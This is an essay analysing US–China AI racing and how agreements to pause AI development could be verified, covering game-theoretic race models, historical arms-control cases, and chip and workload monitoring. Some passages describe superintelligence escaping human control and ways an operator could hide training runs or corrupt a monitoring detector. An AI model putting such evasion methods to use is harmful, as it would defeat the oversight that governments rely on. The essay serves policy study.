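In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against racing by accepting two assumptions that the case for it needs: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argued, even the leader should fear the race. (They call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma".)

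The rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, because a decisive advantage would have to overcome its nuclear deterrent. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited. If the leader finished, its system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, and presumably the leader's own if people lost control of it. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the advantage would have to come from a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave the least time to adapt the methods of control. Finally, the few people who directed the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over others, so an American victory might end American democracy.

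Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, a state can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better once *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

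A second example in their paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its survival would build, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not.

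The two examples differ in how much a state gains by racing when its rival also races. In the first it gains almost nothing, a payoff of 1 instead of 0. In the second it gains more, because finishing first removes the danger from the rival. Both are trust dilemmas, but restraint requires 11% confidence in the rival in the first example and 90% in the second. Governments could plausibly reach 11% confidence in each other but would find 90% very hard. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore settles less than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

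### The case for a decisive lead

Some people accept the danger of losing control and still want to race. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the United States would not prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

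Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument in June 2024. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report it and try to answer it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Aschenbrenner thought a comfortable lead would make the United States safer because the country could "cash in" part of it, using the time for safety research when the work became most dangerous. Two rivals with no lead over each other could not spare that time. The United States could then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall.

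That fear can outweigh a large risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues never value a safe defeat below 0. If a state instead thinks living under its rival's superintelligence would be as bad as winning would be good, *W* becomes 2, and the harm from catastrophe needed to sustain a pause between equals rises from 0.76 to 2.52. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI could still disagree about pausing because one fears its rival more than the other does.

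Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner did not explain how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, or how it would then make China accept its rules. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has, in their view, shown little concern about whether people could control a superintelligence. This last objection seems the most damaging, because Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down at the right moment instead of using all of it to stay ahead.

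The lead might also be less decisive than either side assumes. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect spies to erase any advantage quickly, and the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If they are right, states have less reason to race, and a leader has less to fear from pausing.

### How long a leader can wait alone

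*Agreements Have a Clock* separately models a leader that pauses while the follower keeps going. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Suppose, for example, that the gap is 100 units, and that the follower gains 3.4 units a month from its own research and 13.2 from diffusion. At that speed it would close the gap in six months. But if the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. Once the gap is down to 50 units, diffusion adds only 6.6 a month, and catching up takes 12 months in all. The general formula is

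catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.132 here) and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops (3.9 here). If the follower learned nothing from the leader, catching up would take only the original six months.

The 12-month figure is an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the model takes as a starting point, not a finding about China. According to the calculation, it holds only if about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind. If they depend that heavily on American work, American companies could pause for much longer than those figures suggest, but nobody has measured that dependence.

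A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With the numbers in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that is only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of ability. If the leader goes slower than that, the follower will eventually overtake it unless the leader finishes first. Even a leader that stays ahead has less time to spare as the gap shrinks.

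Caution by the leader can also make the world less safe. In the model, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of a catastrophe caused by either side. One rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This cuts the risk from the leader's own systems, considered alone, from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk to 97%. A second rule, which makes the leader do its research with an older AI model, cuts the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the total to 87%. Both rules delay the leader mostly late in development, when AI is most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. The second rule resembles the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November. A 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research, lowers the total risk to 29%.

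These results depend heavily on assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the model assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. It also assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower's programme continues instead, the risk after the 12-month pause is 94%, only slightly below the 99% from racing. That risk falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

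A leader that pauses alone should therefore share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues think every state has a reason to share such knowledge, because none gains if a rival loses control of its AI. They also think other states would probably adopt it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

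The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower keeps racing during a unilateral pause. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether a real rival would do the same.

### Three cases of unilateral restraint

#### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but President Reagan's government refused to join and carried out more than 20 tests during it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

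American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so it gave up little at first by halting. They also doubted that they could verify a ban. But their main objection was that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. A government that believes this will test whether or not its rival does, and 18 months of Soviet restraint did not change the American position.

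The moratorium had some effect on other Americans. In 1986 a private environmental group arranged with Soviet scientists to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, and the House of Representatives voted to restrict American testing for a year, though the restriction did not become law. Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991. Congress then imposed a nine-month halt from October 1992, which President Clinton later extended. The United States had taken seven years to follow the original example, and by then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

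#### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond but did not wait for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons.

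Both governments had other reasons to get rid of their short-range nuclear weapons. Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup in August 1991, and both Bush's advisers and Gorbachev worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so American nuclear shells fired from western Germany would have landed on friendly territory. Bush's announcement probably did more to speed up the Soviet cuts than to cause them. It also included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

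#### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States announced the following April that it would not conduct such destructive tests. Canada made the same commitment three weeks later, and more than 35 countries had done so by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 in favor of such commitments.

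China, India and Russia, the other countries that had destroyed satellites with missiles, did not make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Most of the countries that followed the United States had no such missile to test. The United States gave up little. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and its pledge lets it keep the missiles and test them without hitting anything. It also relies on satellites more than any rival, so it has the most to lose from debris.

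#### What the rivals gave up

In 1991 the rival responded within days, but it already had good reasons to give up the weapons. The rival state in 1985 refused, when testing still seemed valuable, and the 2022 pledge attracted mainly countries with nothing to give up. None of the three is a clear case of one state's restraint persuading a rival to abandon something it still wanted, and neither is Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. The political scientist Ted Greenwood thought formal agreements had much the same limitation. He wrote in 1986, in a passage quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that none had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue.

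A few cases can't prove that such restraint never works. They also involve weapons that both sides already understood, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would obey its owner. That uncertainty could make a rival more willing to wait than these governments were.

### What would settle the question for the United States and China

China may not be racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser controls on technology so far than in the nuclear arms race, and say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created almost the whole story of such a race. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company, has announced a path to superintelligence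 and more than $53 billion of investment, though this is one company's plan rather than the government's. Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips than American ones, so their slower pace could be due to shortage rather than restraint.

How China uses additional chips would help distinguish between the two explanations. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the Chinese government uses most of the new chips for the largest possible training runs, a shortage was probably what held it back. If it spreads them among factories, hospitals and ordinary services even when it has enough for a frontier run, the claim that it will race regardless becomes much weaker.

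Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that and thinks the risk of losing control of AI is small will race whatever China does. The same president might accept a joint pause if he came to think that the winner could lose everything too. Chinese leaders' beliefs matter just as much, and speeches are weak evidence of them. Either government would give better evidence of its beliefs by delaying a system it badly wanted because of doubts about controlling it. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one, which is a danger only if China's choice depends on what it expects the United States to do.

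The United States could also test China's response directly by holding back frontier training for a few months, in a way that China could observe, and asking for a particular step in return. The delay would have to set the United States back, or China would learn little from it, and the requested step would have to set China back too. A matching delay by China would be good evidence that restraint can be returned, but a refusal would be harder to interpret, since a country that is behind may refuse to stop and still agree once it has caught up. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were not a test of this kind, because they were private decisions and the American government asked China for nothing in return.

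## Whether a breach can be seen and answered in time

If the United States and China tried to hold back together, each would need to see what the other was doing. A treaty or an agency would also have to ensure that a country that cheats would probably end up worse off.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating pays 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, so the agreement deters it only if

chance of being caught in time × penalty > 2

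Often the only penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing too. A side that is caught then gets 1 instead of 5, so only a better than even chance of being caught will deter it.

Detection deters a cheat only if it comes before the hidden programme succeeds. Suppose inspectors take 12 months on average to find a programme, and have the same chance of finding it each month if they haven't already. If the programme needs 12 months to succeed, they have a 63% chance of finding it first. If it needs six months, their chance falls to 39%, and if it needs three, to 22%. To keep deterring the cheat, the penalty would have to rise from 3.2 to 5.1 and then to 9. An agreement can therefore fail because the technology has become faster, even if inspections are as good as before.

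### What inspectors can count

Inspectors do best when a weapon takes a large amount of something rare.

| Technology | What inspectors can count | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Kilograms of plutonium and enriched uranium | Material and plants that a state never declared |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes of agents and their ingredients, shells, production lines | Ordinary chemical plants that switch products |
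| Biological weapons | Fermenters, sealed laboratories, purchases of growth medium | A vial of germs, from which anyone with the skill can grow more |
| Molecular manufacturing | Nothing yet, because nobody has built the machines | A machine that makes its own equipment |
| AI | Chips, data centres, electricity | Copied models, small groups of chips, research |

By July 2023 international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that governments had declared. Inspectors learn much less from a declared stock of biological agents. In Iraq, UN inspectors instead used trade records, which showed that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

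AI chips are expensive and come from a few factories, so tracking them is more like tracking enriched uranium than tracking germs. But inspectors can count every declared chip correctly and still miss a breach, as they did when they checked Iraq's declared uranium.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. One method used large electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and later published much of the technology, but Western experts didn't expect anyone to go back to it because it was so inefficient.

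The programme came to light only because Iraq lost a war in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and an Iraqi defector described the magnets. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets out of a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. By most estimates, Iraq had been one to three years from a bomb.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also prepared to take enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking and to make a single bomb within months. Inspectors who came every six months might have discovered the diversion too late, but coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

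In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to fix these weaknesses. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places where they suspect undeclared work, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles. Samples that inspectors took in Iran in 2003 contained enriched uranium that Iran had not declared.

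More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it for several years and stopped in February 2021. The protocol gives inspectors a much better chance of finding hidden work in states that accept it, but a state that intends to cheat can refuse it.

### Tracking chips and finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides AI verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring known ones.

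New chips are the easiest to track. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the final packaging. Inspectors at these few plants could record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, because governments could halt production if tracking failed.

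The world already has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold 15% of them and has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for.

Governments would declare most of their data centres when they joined, and inspectors would then look for the rest. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusually large for such a small building, so inspectors can usually spot it in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinguishing features.

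The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, in which a computer program found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres seems to hold only for big ones whose owners aren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

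*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether 100,000 chips could be hidden underwater. It finds this feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Hiding the chips in an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

How much this matters depends on the limit. At half capacity, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day, and 1,000 would reach it in less than two weeks. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would take about three years to reach. The higher limit is far easier to police, but it allows training runs roughly as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

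A cheat could also spread one training run over many small sites. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. In one approach, the operator lists all the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors repeat a sample of them in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the listed jobs are genuine and account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a secret training run.

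"Nearly all" has to mean very close to 100% of chip-hours. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can't explain 3% of them, the operator could have used those hours for about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to MIRI's ceiling. The IAEA has the same problem with large plutonium plants.

Another approach is to watch the chips from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program trained only on that pattern then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

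This is a good result, but it comes from a laboratory test on one chip with a small model. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest first recording. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the program failed to detect any of one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts its methods to evade the detector.

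Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model needs to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything else. They think this would need only small changes to existing equipment.

Several other methods exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but offers only a schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as needing more research. It also finds no prototype of a system that would block a training run until all parties had signed to approve it.

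| Method | Where it stands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras that count chips | Governments could start now | The host has to let them in |
| Switching chips off while inspectors watch | Governments could start now | The host loses the use of its existing models |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Nearly ready | They depend on people talking |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs small changes to equipment | Inspectors have to guard the cables |
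| Power sensors | Laboratory test on one chip | The operator can corrupt the first recording |
| Repeating declared jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Unexplained chip-hours |
| Network recorders, proof of training, joint approval | Designs and research | Untested against a determined state |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that operators could get around the devices in or beside the chips until engineers make substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on people inside the data centres, and would be more intrusive than one signed after several years of engineering.

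### Watching research

Chip controls do little to stop someone from working out a better training method on a few machines. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, about half of the innovations behind two leading models were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find all clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to check its results.

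Inspectors would mostly have to learn about research from people. They could interview scientists, place auditors in companies, or search records under a warrant from an international judge. They could also pay informants, as the American securities regulator does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists haven't shown that they are reliable.

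A larger conspiracy is easier to expose. Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure). With 500 members, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 92%, but with 50 it is 22%. Fear and loyalty can make the real chance far smaller. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet it ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected.

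Informants may also become less useful if AI systems take over most research, because a secret project will then need few people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that copied AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers.

A right to inspect does little good if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand challenge inspections, but none has ever done so.

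### Why a FLOP limit weakens

A limit on training restricts computing power, but the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. OpenAI researchers calculated in 2020 that the amount needed for a standard image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computing power needed every six months.

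These differences matter a great deal for a long treaty. If training a model like GPT-6 Astra takes about 10²⁷ FLOP today, the compute needed has to halve about ten times to fall to MIRI's ceiling.

| Halving time | Yearly improvement | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 11.6 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 6.6 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4.2 |

Progress might be slower under a treaty that restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also cites evidence that some of the most important improvements depend on scale, so the savings in a large run may not carry over to a small one. But all three estimates predate AI systems that do a substantial share of the research.

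Governments can keep lowering the limit, but then they have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to break down before the other two tasks, because following a known chip gets no harder as the limit falls. Their argument is a reason to start registering chips early, while dangerous training still needs 100,000 chips and a government has a reasonable chance of finding the sites that matter.

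### The shrinking response window

The response window is the time between detecting a breach and the point after which nobody can answer it. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, defines it more broadly, as the time available for inspectors to find a secret programme and for the other side to react. Gan's game combines this window with the cost of inspection.

In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. Both stop improving their models, but they keep adding computing power. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one side cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

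A side that cheats successfully therefore gains 0.7. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and the cheat gets 1, which is 2.2 less than if it had succeeded. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, inspectors need at least a 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%, chance of catching it in time to deter cheating.

In the model, a follower that started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing power doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors would therefore have less time to detect and answer a breach as the pause went on, even though the leader's visible advantage hadn't changed.

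As the window shrinks, the two sides can keep the chance of detection at 32% by searching harder, which costs more. Each side gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspection. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | Month 25.5 |
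| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and doesn't rely on its discoveries | It never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. In this version, the risk of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%. At month 31.8 the game stops applying, but the agreement doesn't collapse. So little of the 36-month pause remains by then that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

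These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. In the game, the inspectors' findings are always true and public. The leader's own opportunity to cheat is fixed at 12 months, and if it shrinks as well, cooperation could end in month 12.4. The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the model would still finish first after its scheduled restart.

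The standard of deterrence is also low. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a side that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both sides spent the full 1.5 on monitoring at the start, cheating would still succeed about half the time. Governments that feared conquest or extinction would probably want much better odds.

If chips keep accumulating during a pause, the same inspections protect less each year, because a cheat can use the added chips. This conclusion depends less on the numbers. A ban on new training chips, like the one in the inference-only proposal, would slow the decline, though better training methods could also shorten the time available to detect and answer a breach.

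### Answering a breach

Sanctions have been slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, more than four years before the Security Council first imposed sanctions. Gan's window never exceeds 12 months. Governments could agree on automatic penalties in advance, such as cutting off chips and chipmaking machines, and these might stop a small country. The same penalties would hurt China or the United States less, and a country that expected to win the race soon by cheating could tolerate some lost trade.

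Resuming development is faster and needs nobody's permission, but the threat to do so isn't believable if racing is too dangerous. When Gan raises the game's milder risks to the scenario's own 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, but cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone therefore have the least reason to rely on this response.

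The third response is to disable the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that no great power would let another gain a decisive lead or lose control of a superintelligence, so each must expect the others to disable any project that comes close. A state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and finally use missiles.

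Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff exists by default and needs no long negotiation. They call a voluntary halt without verification toothless, because armies want the abilities it would forbid. They still think inspections are useful, because a government that can threaten sabotage can demand access, and inspectors can show that a data centre is only serving customers. They also want both sides to make the steps of escalation clear, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

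Critics doubt that the standoff would stay stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make quiet sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that no project could fully protect itself, because burying a huge data centre would add years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still betray it.

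That is a fair answer for a giant data centre, but not for a smaller site that nobody has found. A government also has to decide when a rival has gone too far. If it strikes too early, it may start a war over an ordinary model, and if it strikes too late, the developer may already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

Past sabotage has mostly just delayed nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into its weapons programme and turned to secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors missed for the next ten years.

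## Whether wider possession steadies a rivalry

If inspections and sabotage only delay a determined rival, several rivals will eventually have the technology. Supporters of broad distribution expect these rivals to settle into a balance and would like to reach it early. Sharing the technology could affect the race differently from the period after it, so its effect on each needs a separate test.

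### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

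A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when µ is small.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely if it wins, which costs 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Cutting pays, so both teams keep doing it until they reach 0.5, where the gain has also fallen to 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With *n* teams, the general result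 is

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it can afford a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With any more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

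| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, with one exception. Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. If the teams knew one another's capabilities, the same change would raise it from about 10% to 22%.

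Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity. A believable promise to share the finished AI would probably reduce it, because the loser of the race would be less badly off. But sharing methods during the race would also make the teams more alike, which in the model means a smaller µ. If sharing halved both *e* and µ for the two teams in the first row, the risk would still be 50% when no team knows any team's capability, and 67% when every team knows them all. The model therefore gives some support to promising the benefits in advance, and much less to sharing the methods early.

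The finding about knowledge seems to count against the openness that Bohr wanted. But it depends on assuming that a team slightly better than its rival is certain to win, so a team that knows its rival's position knows exactly how much safety to give up. Nobody yet knows what steps lead to transformative AI, though. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't use what they learn about each other to keep a bargain.

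### A bargain that depends on the gap

*The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), makes both of these criticisms and models a race between two states over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may lead to a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, which ends the race.

A pact can keep the two states from racing. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets new technology without paying to develop it, and the leader is sure to finish first. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

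Whether the pact holds depends on the size of the gap. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculated, losing the race costs four times as much as winning is worth:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it breaks the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- If it is two behind, both sides keep the pact.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact, because the laggard is too weak a threat to be worth paying.

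They call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the laggard would keep doing research without a deal, however far behind it was. If those advances are worth little, a distant laggard will give up, so a large gap is enough to prevent a race. If they are worth too much, no gap will prevent one. When losing is only as bad as winning is good, the leader in this example prefers to race at every gap.

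Paying the laggard often can't replace sharing discoveries with it. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the payments would end. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before then, so the leader has little reason to begin paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to punish a broken promise. In other cases, though, payments work where sharing doesn't.

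The pact can survive some secrecy. A laggard doing hidden research has to pay for it and can't openly use the results, and an accident may expose it. For some values in the model, these risks and limits deter the laggard even if the leader has no inspectors. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

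Stafford and Trager see a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build one within a decade. The superpowers revised their draft from the second half of 1967, and the final version promised access to civilian technology. The superpowers had reason to offer those countries a concession because they were fairly close to building a bomb, but most were still far enough from it to accept.

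The evidence on whether this bargain worked is mixed. Some studies found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also found that members of the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Another study found that after India's 1974 test led suppliers to demand membership, the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join.

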